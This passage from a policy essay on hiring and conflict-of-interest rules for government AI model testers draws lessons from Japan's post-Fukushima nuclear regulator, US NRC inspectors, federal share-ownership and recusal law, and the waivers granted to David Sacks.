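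The bank studies found that state examiners were more lenient with banks when the local economy was weak, which points to a risk unrelated to examiners' future jobs. Governments now badly want AI investment, and the EU AI Office and CAISI both have duties to support the industry alongside their testing. A ban on moves to labs would not prevent this kind of leniency, or leniency that results from a lack of training.

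The risk of needless complexity under the schooling view applies mainly to the EU. The EU AI Office enforces detailed rules, and staff who had helped to interpret them would be useful to a lab's compliance department, so they have some reason to prefer guidance that only insiders understand. CAISI and AISI have no rules of their own to complicate, though they could recommend elaborate tests that labs would need experts to run.

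Kempf argues that banning analysts from all moves to industry would weaken their incentive to do good work more than banning them only from firms they had recently rated. Under the narrow ban, an analyst who couldn't join one bank could still impress a dozen others. This compromise would work less well for AI, because a tester at a body that examines every major lab may have worked on models from all of them within a year, and would then be barred from joining any of them. The body could avoid this by assigning each tester to only one or two labs, but the testers would then become more familiar with those labs' staff.

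It might also help if more private auditing firms, insurers and cyber security companies hired AI testers, because a reputation for toughness would then be worth more, as it apparently was for SEC lawyers. However, auditing firms whose customers are the labs might prefer slightly more lenient testers.

Researchers could in principle study AI testers as Agarwal and colleagues studied bank examiners. Two government bodies sometimes test the same model, as AISI and CAISI did with GPT-5.5, so researchers could compare their findings and follow the testers' later careers. But to detect favouritism towards future employers of a tenth of a standard deviation, the size of the effect among credit analysts, a study would need about 1,600 independent judgements from testers who later joined the lab in question and another 1,600 from testers who didn't, by the usual statistical standards. With so few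 testers and a limited number of new models each year, favouritism of that size could go on for a long time before it showed up in any data.

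## Evidence from nuclear regulators

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan changed the rules on who could work for its nuclear regulator and where staff could work after leaving. Japan's experience is useful for AI because nuclear expertise is similarly concentrated. Almost everyone who understands reactors learned about them at a company that builds or runs them, or at a public body that promotes nuclear power.

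The evidence on nuclear regulators differs in kind from the studies of bank examiners and credit analysts. Each country has only one nuclear regulator, so nobody can compare Japan's reformed regulator with an unreformed one. Official records and press reports show fairly well who held which job and what they decided, but they are much weaker evidence of why people made those decisions.

### The regulator inside Japan's energy ministry

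In 2011 Japan's reactor safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between NISA and the rest of METI as part of ordinary civil service careers. *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency* (Sekine) reports that 354 METI employees were on loan to NISA in early 2012. An official who was tough on a power company could soon be back in a ministry that wanted the company to succeed.

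Rotation also put people in charge who knew little about reactors. Katayama, who ran NISA's planning division during the accident, said in the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Inaugural Press Conference of the Secretary-General* (2022) that this had been his first job in nuclear regulation. NISA had planned to use computer forecasts of the radiation to decide whom to protect. When the forecasts proved unusable, he and his colleagues had to work out what to do from scratch, without understanding the basic principles of protecting residents.

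Many officials also took jobs in the industry after retiring. The Japanese use the term *amakudari*, "descent from heaven", for a senior civil servant's move from a ministry to a comfortable job at a company or organisation it oversees. In May 2011 METI disclosed that 68 of its former officials had taken posts at power companies over about 50 years. One of them, Toru Ishida, had run METI's energy agency and became an adviser to TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, within months of retiring.

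Ministries traditionally arranged these retirement jobs, until a 2007 law banned the practice. An official who wanted a good post therefore had to stay on good terms with the ministry, which in METI's case meant not causing trouble for nuclear power. This incentive differed from that of a patent examiner who hopes to impress one law firm.

Japan's parliament appointed a ten-member commission to investigate the Fukushima accident. After 900 hours of hearings, it concluded in 2012 that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident*. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* reports, for example, that NISA had told the power companies they did not need to plan for a station blackout, the loss of the plant's electricity supply, which the tsunami then caused. The commission thought the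 accident might have been preventable if NISA had adopted requirements like those the United States introduced after the attacks of September 2001.

The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* states that "the lack of expertise resulted in 'regulatory capture'". NISA, the nuclear regulator, deferred to TEPCO, the plant's operator, partly out of ignorance, which supports the case for governments competing for expert staff. But the commission mainly blamed the way Japan had organised regulation, not the competence of individuals, which supports the case for separating regulators from industry. The two findings are compatible, since the system kept putting inexperienced people in important jobs.

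NISA's advice on blackouts is documented, but the claim that rotation and *amakudari* helped cause it is an inference, though a reasonable one. The commission did not need to show that a particular official had traded a decision for a job, and a safety agency can underestimate a tsunami for other reasons.

### The no-return rule

In June 2012 Japan's parliament passed an act to replace NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, under the Environment Ministry. A chair and four commissioners lead it. The prime minister appoints them for five years with the consent of both houses of parliament, and none may be working for a nuclear operator (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012, English text). A secretariat of civil servants does most of the daily work.

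The "no-return rule" bars all staff of the Japanese nuclear regulator's secretariat from transferring to government bodies that promote nuclear power. An official who came from METI and can't go back has less reason to please it. The rule is in a supplementary article reproduced in the Cabinet Secretariat's *Related Provisions and Supplementary Resolutions*.

The government had first planned a much weaker rule. Sekine reported that it would have covered seven senior posts in an agency of 485 people, because the government worried that officials would refuse to join if they couldn't return. More than 70 percent of the agency's staff would have come from METI, and the agency expected to hire only 12 people of its own in the first year. Japan had already applied a no-return rule to senior officials when it separated its financial regulator from the Finance Ministry in 1998, but one of them returned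 to the ministry in 2009.

Parliament extended the nuclear rule to everyone but allowed exceptions during the first five years if an official's motivation or aptitude made a transfer unavoidable. A lower house committee asked the government to follow the spirit of the rule even during that period. An upper house committee asked the government to avoid damaging morale or recruitment.

The act also told the government to improve pay for specialists and to recruit actively from universities, research institutes and private companies, including foreign ones. So the rule stops staff from returning to the ministry but still lets people join from industry. In *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), CNIC, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, found that people seconded from regulated companies and their subcontractors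 work in the authority's licensing departments and regional offices. They are a small part of a staff of 1,064, but their number has grown significantly since 2012. They may not work on matters related to their home company or hold a post that could involve giving it a licence.

The authority was independent of METI but still lacked enough specialists. Many specialists worked for the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), a public body that had done technical analysis and some inspections for NISA, so the government merged JNES into the authority. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Act on the Dissolution of JNES* (2013) transferred JNES's assets and debts to the state, and about 400 of its staff joined the authority in March 2014. Many of them had worked in the nuclear industry earlier in their careers, but by then they were public employees with years of experience checking reactors.

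### What changed after 2012

According to Jiji Press's *Ten Years of the Nuclear Regulation Authority* (2022), the authority introduced much stricter safety standards in July 2013, which required power companies to prepare for severe accidents. Companies had to assume larger earthquakes and tsunamis at nearly every plant, and the first restart under the standards took more than two years. Operators retired 15 reactors, not counting Fukushima Daiichi, as safety costs rose. The authority also judged the operator of Monju, a trouble-prone experimental reactor, unfit to run it, and the government closed the reactor the following year.

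The authority was less strict about how long reactors could run. A minister had promised that they would run for more than 40 years only in extremely exceptional cases, but by September 2022 the authority had approved all four of the extension applications it had decided.

It is impossible to say how much of this was due to the no-return rule. Any Japanese regulator would have faced a furious public after Fukushima, and one still inside METI would probably have tightened its standards too. The law that introduced the new staff rules also gave the authority stronger powers.

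Inspections were one problem that independence did not fix. A team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited in 2016, more than three years after the authority opened. Its leader, Philippe Jamet, called the inspection system "very complex and very rigid" and said inspectors should be able to go where they wanted at any time (Claims Journal, 2016). An earlier mission had raised the same issue in 2007. Japan introduced a new system in 2020, and Katayama said inspectors now have free access and sit in on power companies' internal meetings.

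The IAEA returned in 2026, and Kaifu (2026) said in *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* that its mission had observed a highly independent regulator. Kaifu represents Japan, so this is a favourable summary, and a visiting team can check laws and procedures more easily than it can detect informal pressure.

### Former METI officials at the top

In July 2022 Katayama became secretary-general, the top job in the regulator's secretariat, which left former METI officials in all three of its most senior posts. Katayama told reporters that this was a coincidence of age and seniority, that he had not helped promote nuclear power since joining the authority, and that people should judge him by what he did. He also said he had stopped going to reunions with the colleagues who had joined METI in the same year.

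The no-return rule had probably affected Katayama much as parliament intended, since he had spent ten years at or around the authority without returning to METI. But the rule couldn't change where he had trained, and an authority that inherited most of its staff from NISA was likely to have former METI officials among its leaders for a generation.

That summer, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's government was looking for ways to keep old reactors running longer. According to an Asahi Shimbun editorial reproduced in RNA News' *Credible nuclear regulation needs independence, transparency* (2023), the secretariat held seven closed-door meetings and dozens of phone calls about reactor lifetimes with METI's energy agency, starting at the end of July. It kept no records of the meetings and did not tell the five commissioners, who did not ask it to start reviewing the rules until October. Matsukubo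 (2022), in *Analysis of the Secretariat's Advance Study of Reactor Lifetimes*, adds that the secretariat had given three officials extra posts before the commissioners took up the issue.

The secretariat denied that it had negotiated over safety rules. According to the editorial, this was hard to believe because the secretariat had asked METI's agency to remove some safety provisions from a planned bill and had begun to consider its own bill.

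In 2023 the authority approved the change, with one commissioner, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, voting against. The 60-year limit on a reactor's life moved from the regulator's law to one that METI administers. Some of the time a reactor spends shut down no longer counts towards the limit, so reactors can run for longer, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), an industry body. The authority checks each reactor's safety after 30 years and at least every ten years after that. There is a reasonable argument for having METI decide how long Japan needs a reactor and the regulator decide whether it is safe.

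The unrecorded meetings are well documented, and the secretariat admitted to them, but there is no evidence that they happened because its leaders came from METI. Departments preparing related laws often talk to each other, and leaders from another ministry might have held the same meetings.

The authority responded by deciding to publish records of its meetings with bodies that promote nuclear power. The log for April 2026, *Meetings with Regulated Parties and Organisations Covered by the No-Return Rule* (2026), lists a one-hour meeting with METI's nuclear policy division about developing the nuclear workforce. When announced, the policy did not cover phone calls, which is an obvious gap. Still, publishing these records costs little and doesn't deter recruits, so it is one of the reform's more attractive measures.

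### An ageing workforce

Almost half of the authority's staff are 50 or older, as are more than two-thirds of its inspectors (122 of 178). These figures come from *Formulating the Nuclear Regulation Authority's Personnel Strategy*, a paper that the secretariat put to the commissioners in September 2026.

Most of the authority's older staff joined after working elsewhere, but it now struggles to recruit experienced people for its central tasks of reviewing safety applications and inspecting plants. It hired 18 for this work in the 2014 fiscal year, one in 2022, 14 in 2023 and one in 2026 as of early September. Over the previous three years, only 16 percent of experienced applicants had wanted to do either task.

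The no-return rule may have contributed, since a job is less appealing when it leaves fewer options for moving on, but the paper doesn't measure this and there are other likely causes. In *Human Resource Development in Nuclear Regulation*, Yamanaka (2026), who chairs the authority, blames the accident for a fall in the number of students who want to study nuclear subjects or work in the industry. Yamanaka also presents figures, apparently for the whole civil service, in which successful candidates in engineering and physics filled between 43 and 66 percent of planned places.

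The IAEA's 2026 mission recommended that the government make it easier for staff to move in and out of the authority. The new strategy promises more exchanges with other ministries, local governments and private organisations. It also commits the authority to examining the problems caused by the no-return rule and the limits on later employment, while protecting its independence. It does not commit the authority to abolishing the no-return rule. The Japan Innovation Party's *Proposals on Energy Security* (2026) also calls for the government to reconsider the employment limits, but the party's aim is to get reactors approved faster, so it is not a neutral judge of the problems they cause.

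A small case from 2017 shows how strict rules can prohibit harmless behaviour. A researcher on loan to the Nuclear Regulation Authority from a national research institute had already agreed to return early. The institute told the researcher to apply for a better job there before the loan ended, and the researcher did. According to the authority's *On a Breach of the Re-employment Rules* (2017), this broke the law on job-seeking by officials, although the application could have waited until the researcher was back.

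Under the strategy, the authority would also consider posting experienced recruits to the local offices where their previous work is most relevant. It would watch for signs that they were too friendly with the operator or interfered too much. This is nearly the opposite of keeping people away from their old employer, and suggests how valuable familiarity with a particular plant has become to an authority short of inspectors.

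### Resident inspectors in the United States

The United States separated nuclear regulation from promotion long before Japan did, by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in 1975, and since the late 1970s it has kept inspectors at nuclear power plants full time. A plant normally has at least two resident inspectors, who live nearby and can go almost anywhere on the site without notice. They walk through the plant, watch the control room, read maintenance records and attend meetings, so they can notice problems the operator has not reported.

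Inspectors based at a nuclear plant see the same people every day for years and may come to trust them too much. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore limits an inspector to seven years at one plant. It also bars inspectors from owning shares in the companies they oversee.

Rotation means that inspectors have less experience of the plant they oversee. If every inspector stayed for the full seven years, the average inspector at any time would have been at the plant for three and a half years, compared with ten if inspectors stayed for 20. Someone who has watched the same pumps for a decade may recognise an odd noise that a newcomer wouldn't. Moving house every few years is also hard on families, which makes the job less attractive to people who could work for a power company and stay put.

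The NRC rotates inspectors at all American nuclear plants, so researchers can't compare them with plants that don't rotate to tell whether rotation makes inspectors stricter. Rotation also can't prevent leniency among the inspectors' managers. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. The resident inspectors had missed it. NRC managers had also let the plant run several weeks past the date by which their staff wanted it shut for inspection. The agency's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to reduce the cost to the owner.

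### Jeffrey Merrifield's job search

NRC commissioners oversee the whole industry, so they can't rotate away from it. Federal law instead requires officials to stay out of matters that would affect a company they are negotiating with for a job.

Jeffrey Merrifield was a commissioner of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from 1998 to 2007 and then joined the Shaw Group, an engineering company that built nuclear plants. The NRC's inspector general later found that he had voted on matters that could affect companies with which he was discussing jobs, when he should have recused himself. He was not criminally charged.

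Merrifield's documented failure is that he took part in the votes. This does not establish that he voted differently because of the job, and other commissioners voted on the same matters. But the case illustrates why asking officials about their plans on the day they resign isn't enough, since Merrifield had already voted by then.

### Hiring powers without hiring

Congress tried to strengthen the NRC's workforce in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, a law to speed up the licensing of new reactors. The act lets the NRC's chair appoint exceptionally well-qualified people directly, create fixed-term posts, pay above the ordinary scale (up to a ceiling), and offer signing and performance bonuses. Like the bank regulators, the NRC recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, so it is better able than NIST's AI testing centre to fund higher pay and bonuses.

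Six months later, President Trump froze most federal civilian hiring. In May 2025 he ordered a reorganisation of the NRC and an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. In August the Financial Times reported that almost 200 people had left the agency since January, about 7 percent of its roughly 2,800 staff.

These events make it very hard to judge how well the act's pay and hiring powers work. Bonuses may well attract engineers in normal times, but they can't do much during a hiring freeze. Some of those who left would have retired anyway, and others took government offers to resign. Political risk may have mattered more than salary to some people, as with Collin Burns at CAISI.

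The job is also changing. In an April 2026 announcement about faster reactor reviews, the NRC (2026) said its purpose includes "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society". The regulator's mission again includes some promotion of nuclear power, half a century after Congress separated promotion from regulation. This might discourage engineers who joined to enforce safety rules, though others may be glad to help build reactors.

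### Lessons for AI testers

The Japanese reform was mainly meant to make the nuclear regulator independent of METI, the ministry that also promoted nuclear power. The debate about AI testers is mainly about independence from companies, but testers face a similar conflict of interest within government because most have been placed in bodies that also promote AI. A no-return rule would address part of this problem by stopping AISI's staff from moving to government teams that try to attract the labs, but it would also close a natural career path for employees of a small institute.

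Japan could staff an independent nuclear regulator because hundreds of specialists already worked for NISA and JNES. No government has a comparable group of AI testers to transfer to a new regulator. AISI, with just over 100 technical staff, probably comes closest.

Knowledge also stays useful much longer in nuclear power than in AI. A reactor can run for 60 years, and an inspector who learned how one worked in the 1990s still knows a great deal about it, whereas an AI tester's knowledge of a model may be of little use two years later. Rotating staff should therefore lose less expertise in AI. A public body could move its testers from one lab's models to another's every year or so, though they would lose some understanding of how the previous lab works. Because there are only a few major labs, testers would also soon return to the first one.

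Resident inspectors are an appealing model for auditing AI labs because they would narrow the gap between what labs and outside testers know. A tester based at a lab could watch how it trained a model instead of waiting for a few days' access before release. The NRC's inspectors have a legal right to be at nuclear plants, but AISI and its American counterpart would need a lab's permission to base testers there, and the lab could withdraw it from a tester who caused too much trouble.

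AI knowledge goes out of date quickly, so any rule that discourages recruits is more dangerous for an AI testing body than for a nuclear regulator. Japan's nuclear regulator has hired few experienced inspectors in several recent years, and its older staff have kept the work going. If an AI testing body couldn't recruit for two years, its staff would never have worked on the kind of model they were testing.

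## Shares and recusal for staff who come from labs

American nuclear inspectors are not allowed to own shares in the companies they oversee. An inspector who owns some can usually sell them in a day, but a researcher from a private AI lab may not find a buyer for years, and the shares may be most of the researcher's savings. Whether a government can safely hire such researchers depends on what it requires them to do with their shares and which tests it bars them from.

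### The American criminal ban

Section 208 of Title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime for federal officials to work on a matter that they know will affect their own finances. The ban covers part-time advisers as well as full-time engineers, and the penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a wilful breach. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) explains the conditions through examples.

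The official must take part "personally and substantially". Investigating, recommending, advising and directly supervising someone else's work all count, but peripheral help does not. In one example, a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a company that her agency is investigating may still tell the investigators whether they have room to hire more staff. An engineer who tries to draw out a model's abilities is clearly taking part in a test, while a clerk who pays the computing bill probably isn't.

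The work must also concern a "particular matter", meaning one that focuses on specific companies or a narrow class of them. A regulation for meat-packing plants counts, but a safety rule for all employers does not. A test of one lab's model would count, and a standard that applied only to frontier labs presumably would too.

Finally, the matter must have a "direct and predictable" effect on the official's finances. The size of the effect is irrelevant, but it can't depend on a chain of speculative events. Voluntary testing less clearly meets this requirement, because a report from CAISI costs a lab money only if somebody acts on it. But a serious finding can plausibly delay a release, so a tester who risks prosecution would be unwise to rely on the argument that the effect is speculative.

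A spouse's or minor child's finances count as the official's own. This matters in San Francisco, where a tester may well be married to someone at a lab. Under the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024), the spouse's shares count even before they vest. If the spouse receives only a salary, the ban is limited to matters that would affect the spouse's job or pay. A tester whose spouse holds shares can't solve the problem alone, because the spouse would have to give up their shares too.

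Prosecutions under the ban are rare. TRAC, a research centre that collects federal enforcement records, lists two for the 2026 fiscal year on its page *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. The ban probably influences officials mainly through the advice ethics staff give them.

### Exemptions and waivers

Officials may own small amounts of listed shares in companies that their work affects. The limits depend on the kind of matter, and shares owned by a spouse or minor children count toward them.

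| Kind of matter | Example from AI testing | Most an official may own |
|---|---|---|
| The company is a party | A test of that company's model | $15,000 in all the companies involved |
| The company is not a party but the matter affects it | A test of a rival's model | $25,000 in all the affected companies |
| A rule for a whole industry | A testing standard for frontier labs | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all |

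The first limit was $5,000 until the Office of Government Ethics raised it in *67 FR 12443* (2002). Officials can own any amount of a diversified fund, but no more than $50,000 in funds that concentrate on the affected industry. A tester's ordinary pension fund should therefore cause no trouble, though $60,000 in a technology fund might.

The exemptions cover only publicly traded securities, so they don't help someone with shares in a private lab. The ethics office's guidance excludes unlisted shares "regardless of their value". It also excludes options and restricted stock units (promises of shares once an employee has met certain conditions), even when the company is listed. As a result, owning $500 of a private lab's shares would bar an official from a matter involving that lab, even though an official could own $14,000 of Microsoft shares and still work on a matter involving Microsoft.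 The exemptions would cover Anthropic shares once the company completed its planned Nasdaq listing, but few former staff would own little enough to qualify.

Anyone whose holdings exceed the limits needs a waiver. To grant one, the official responsible for the appointment must decide, in writing and in advance, that the financial interest is not substantial enough to affect the person's integrity at work. The person's good character is not a valid reason for a waiver. The official may consider the size of the holding, its share of the person's wealth, how much judgement the job requires and how badly the government needs the person. Members of formal advisory committees face an easier test, which requires only that the need for their services outweigh the potential conflict.

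Considering what fraction of a person's wealth their shares make up tends to favour the rich. Shares worth $1.8 million are 0.18 percent of a $1 billion fortune, but 75 percent of the wealth of an engineer with $600,000 in other assets. An official who gave this factor much weight would be more likely to clear the billionaire, although both people could gain or lose the same amount.

### Tax on forced sales and the year after leaving a lab

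People who sell shares at a profit normally owe capital gains tax. If the government directs an official to sell, the official may be able to postpone the tax by getting a certificate of divestiture before the sale. The official must then put the proceeds into US government securities or diversified funds within 60 days, and pays the tax when selling those investments. Special government employees, who work no more than 130 days a year, can't use this relief. Recruits who sell before their first day to remove a conflict can't use it either, because the certificate is only for people already in government.

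Even after selling their shares, a tester may have to wait before working on a former employer's models. For a year after leaving a company, federal staff should stay out of matters in which it is a party if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless their agency authorises them to take part. One example in the regulations is an environmental engineer who now checks whether his old employer, a waste company, is following the rules. He will receive a fixed company pension of $500 a month. The criminal ban doesn't apply because his work is very unlikely to affect the company's ability to pay the pension, but he still has to consider whether he would look impartial. A former lab researcher who had sold every share would be in much the same position.

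A short-staffed agency benefits from the power to authorise exceptions, but it may badly need the help of the person whose case it is deciding.

Professors on loan may work on some matters involving companies that fund their universities. In another of the regulations' examples, a university researcher may review a company's heart device while the company pays the university to help develop a dialysis device, but may not review the dialysis device. By the same reasoning, a professor on loan could test a lab's model while the lab funded unrelated work at the professor's university. A testing body that wants to prevent this would need a stricter rule of its own, such as the EU scientific panel's ban on contracts with AI providers.

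### Ian Hogarth's agreement and the European rule

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, owned stakes in several AI companies when he was appointed chair of the British taskforce that later became AISI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) summarises what he agreed with the department's most senior civil servant in June 2023. He sold his shares in three companies that fell within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, which officials considered outside that scope. He kept out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and promised not to share non-public information with his outside interests.

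The agreement fixed the sale price at the shares' value when Hogarth became chair. If a stake was worth £100,000 then and £300,000 when he sold it, he would have received £100,000. He therefore had nothing to gain by delaying the sale or by helping the company in the meantime. Matt Clifford later accepted a similar limit on his stake in Faculty. American rules instead let officials who divest sell at the market price. Giving up a few years' gains on one stake is much easier for a successful investor than for an engineer whose shares make up most of their life savings.

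Hogarth kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from them. This might be a good solution for shares that nobody will buy. But part of the conflict would remain if the owner could still lose money on the shares, because a damaging finding could lower their value. Giving the shares to a charity would remove the owner's stake in both gains and losses.

Hogarth also remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm. He agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies directly within AISI's scope and to have no direct economic interest in them, except as a passive minority investor in a fund. An engineer who examines models every day would need simpler terms, since almost all of that work is within scope. The Civil Service Management Code, which applies to ordinary British officials, allows them to own shares but not to take part in decisions that could affect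 the shares' value. They must declare relevant holdings and follow their department's instructions on whether to keep them.

The EU rule is broader and less precise. In their letter against the EU's industrial AI envoy, The Good Lobby and its allies quoted Article 11 of the Staff Regulations, which also applies to special advisers. Officials may not deal with a matter in which they have a personal interest "such as to impair" their independence, particularly a family or financial one. They must report such an interest, and the institution can take them off the matter. If a company is under the institution's authority, they may not keep a stake in it large enough to threaten their independence.

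The Staff Regulations set no monetary limit, so the Commission could let an official keep €500 of shares in a private lab, which would be disqualifying under American law, or object to €14,000 of listed shares that American law would allow. This flexibility is sensible, but an engineer in San Francisco considering a move to Brussels can't easily work out in advance what they would have to sell. The EU AI Office can also fine labs, so its officials' work can affect a lab's value more directly than a voluntary test can.

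### An engineer with $3.6 million of lab shares

The engineer in the earlier example leaves a private lab halfway through a four-year share grant, when the vested and unvested halves are worth $1.8 million each. The engineer wants to join CAISSI on a salary of $160,000.

The engineer loses any unvested shares on resigning. These are worth more than 11 years of the new salary, but losing them removes that part of the conflict. The lab might offer to let some shares vest early, say the next six months' worth ($450,000). Under the ethics office's guidance, a benefit of more than $10,000 can require the engineer to stay out of matters involving the lab for two years, unless the lab does the same for people who leave for other jobs. If the shares vest after the engineer joins the government, they might also count as illegal outside pay. Early vesting could therefore make the engineer less useful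 to CAISSI.

An engineer on leave from the lab might be able to keep unvested restricted stock units (RSUs), because the Department of Justice concluded that they don't generally break the ban on outside pay. But its opinion doesn't cover section 208, which bars officials from work that affects their finances. RSUs create a conflict under that section as soon as an employee receives them, so the engineer could keep them and still be unable to test the lab's models.

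The vested shares are harder to deal with, because the engineer keeps them after leaving the lab. A waiver is unlikely for a holding this large in a job that requires so much judgement, so the engineer has to either sell the shares or stay out of a lot of work.

Private companies usually restrict who may buy their shares and often reserve the right to buy them first. Employees may therefore have to wait until the company organises a sale, which might happen once a year, limit how much each person can sell or exclude former staff. If the company lists on a stock market, employees typically have to wait about six months before they can sell. Many private companies also attach a second condition to RSUs, under which employees receive no shares until the company lists or someone buys it. Until then, an employee has nothing to sell, and giving up the units may be the only quick way to end the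 conflict.

Suppose this engineer owns ordinary shares and finds a buyer who will take them at a 20 percent discount, for $1.44 million. If the engineer has already paid income tax on the shares at a value of $840,000, the taxable gain is $600,000, and a 20 percent tax on it is $120,000.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| All shares before the engineer resigns | $3,600,000 |
| Unvested shares lost on resignation | −$1,800,000 |
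| Discount on the vested shares | −$360,000 |
| Tax, unless the engineer can postpone it | −$120,000 |
| Cash left | $1,320,000 |

Joining CAISI costs the engineer $2.16 million in lost shares and discount, or 13.5 years' salary. This excludes tax on the sale of shares, which the engineer would have owed at some point anyway. The engineer also misses any later rise in the share price, but is protected if it falls. Collin Burns reportedly took a loss of this kind when he gave up valuable Anthropic shares to join CAISI, where he stayed for four days.

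### Shares in a rival of the lab under test

If the engineer can't find a buyer for their shares, recusal is the main alternative. At a public body that runs 20 tests a year, four on each of five labs, an engineer who owns shares in Lab A could still work on 16 tests, which seems manageable.

But a bad finding about Lab B could make Lab A more valuable. If it delays Lab B's next model and some customers switch, Lab A's value might rise by 0.5 percent, and the engineer would gain $9,000. A 2 percent rise would be worth $36,000, almost a quarter of the engineer's salary. The finding could also scare customers away from all such models. The engineer would then lose money, and so might prefer to be lenient with Lab B. It is therefore hard to predict whether the shares would make the engineer harsher or more lenient.

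American law already covers this kind of conflict. In one of the regulations' examples, an adviser to the Food and Drug Administration may review a new cancer drug while owning $20,000 of shares in the company that makes the only competing drug, because the limit is $25,000 for companies that are affected but not directly involved. Shares in private labs don't qualify for that exemption, so a cautious ethics official could keep the engineer out of all 20 tests. The engineer might also have to avoid work on standards that apply only to frontier labs. Research on general statistical methods would probably still be allowed, but it makes little use of lab experience. Clifford's offer to recuse himself at ARIA had the same problem, because Anthropic's interests overlapped with so much of the agency's work.

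Many more staff can work on each test if those who came from labs sell their shares. Suppose ten engineers work on elicitation, and three of them recently came from Lab A, two from Lab B and one from Lab C. If all six still own lab shares and are barred from testing the models of their old employer and its rivals, only the other four can work on any test. If all six have sold, they are barred only from testing their old employer's models, and only for a year. During that year, seven engineers can test Lab A's models, eight can test Lab B's, nine can test Lab C's, and all ten can test anyone else's.

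Labs could make it easier for former employees to sell their shares by letting them take part in the labs' organised share sales. Ideally, labs would offer this to everyone who leaves, because offering it only to people who join a regulator could look like a payment.

### David Sacks's waivers

The best-known American waivers for someone with AI investments went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He was a special government employee and did not test models. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar* quotes a White House memo of 5 March 2025, which waived any conflict over "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry. Trump had fired the head of the Office of Government Ethics a month earlier. In June, Axios (2025) reported that, according to a second memo, Sacks was selling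 his holdings in companies such as xAI and Meta.

Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The New York Times put the number at 449. SFist's *Trump's SF AI and Crypto Czar David Sacks Apparently Enriching Himself* (2025) adds that disclosures listed many of these companies as hardware or software companies, though the companies marketed themselves as AI companies. The count is only a rough measure of the conflict, because almost any software company can now claim a tie to AI and the count doesn't reflect the value of the stakes.

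Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, the public could not verify the factual claims in the crypto waiver because Sacks's financial disclosure form was not available. In September 2025, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) announced that seven Democratic lawmakers and Bernie Sanders, an independent, were asking whether Sacks had worked more than the 130 days his status allowed.

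Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments "at a substantial cost" to his net worth, and that the ethics office had approved his waivers. His lawyer accused the Times of a "willful misunderstanding" of his role, according to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest 'Hit Piece' a 'Willful Misunderstanding'*. Friends in the industry praised his work. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who opposes his policies, said Sacks's judgement worried him more than the conflicts.

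The sales were a real sacrifice, but they don't resolve the complaint about the investments Sacks kept. The public couldn't check the figures needed to judge whether those were too small to influence him. The ethics office's approval is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the regulations only require officials to consult the office when practicable and leave the decision to whoever made the appointment.

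Sacks was co-chairing the president's council of science advisers by June 2026, when a new executive order set the period for voluntary model reviews at 30 days. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reports that he welcomed the change from 90 days in an earlier version because labs could take part without delaying releases. His support is not evidence that his AI investments influenced him, since plenty of people without such investments would agree. But the length of a review matters a great deal to both labs and testers, so the public has good reason to want to know what someone advising on it owns.

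The crypto waiver covered policy for a whole industry, not decisions about a named company. A similar waiver would be of little use to a model tester, whose work nearly always concerns a named company. It could allow an adviser with shares in a lab to help decide how long every test lasts, but it would not allow an engineer with the same shares to run one.

### How recruits treat the company they left

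Selling shares doesn't end a staff member's friendships or grudges at their former lab. DeHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers from private firms performed much like other SEC lawyers, which is mildly reassuring. But the study compares lawyers by background, so it can't show how any of them treated clients of their own former firm. The older studies of broadcasting commissioners have the same weakness, so this research gives little support to either side.

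Inspectors of auditing firms are a closer comparison. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board checks the work of companies' auditors and has hired many of its inspectors from the firms it oversees. Four firms dominate that market, much as a few labs dominate frontier AI. With the board's internal records, researchers could compare the faults that inspectors found at their old firm with those that colleagues found there, then repeat the comparison at the other firms. The results would still need careful interpretation, because inspectors who know where their old firm hides its problems might find more of them yet describe each one too leniently.

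A testing body could check for bias by asking staff to rate how serious a set of findings is with the lab's name removed, and then again with the name included. If former employees of the lab became more lenient only when they saw its name, managers would have a good reason to keep them away from its tests. Experienced staff might recognise some models even without the name, which would make the bias harder to detect.

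### Which recusals the public can see

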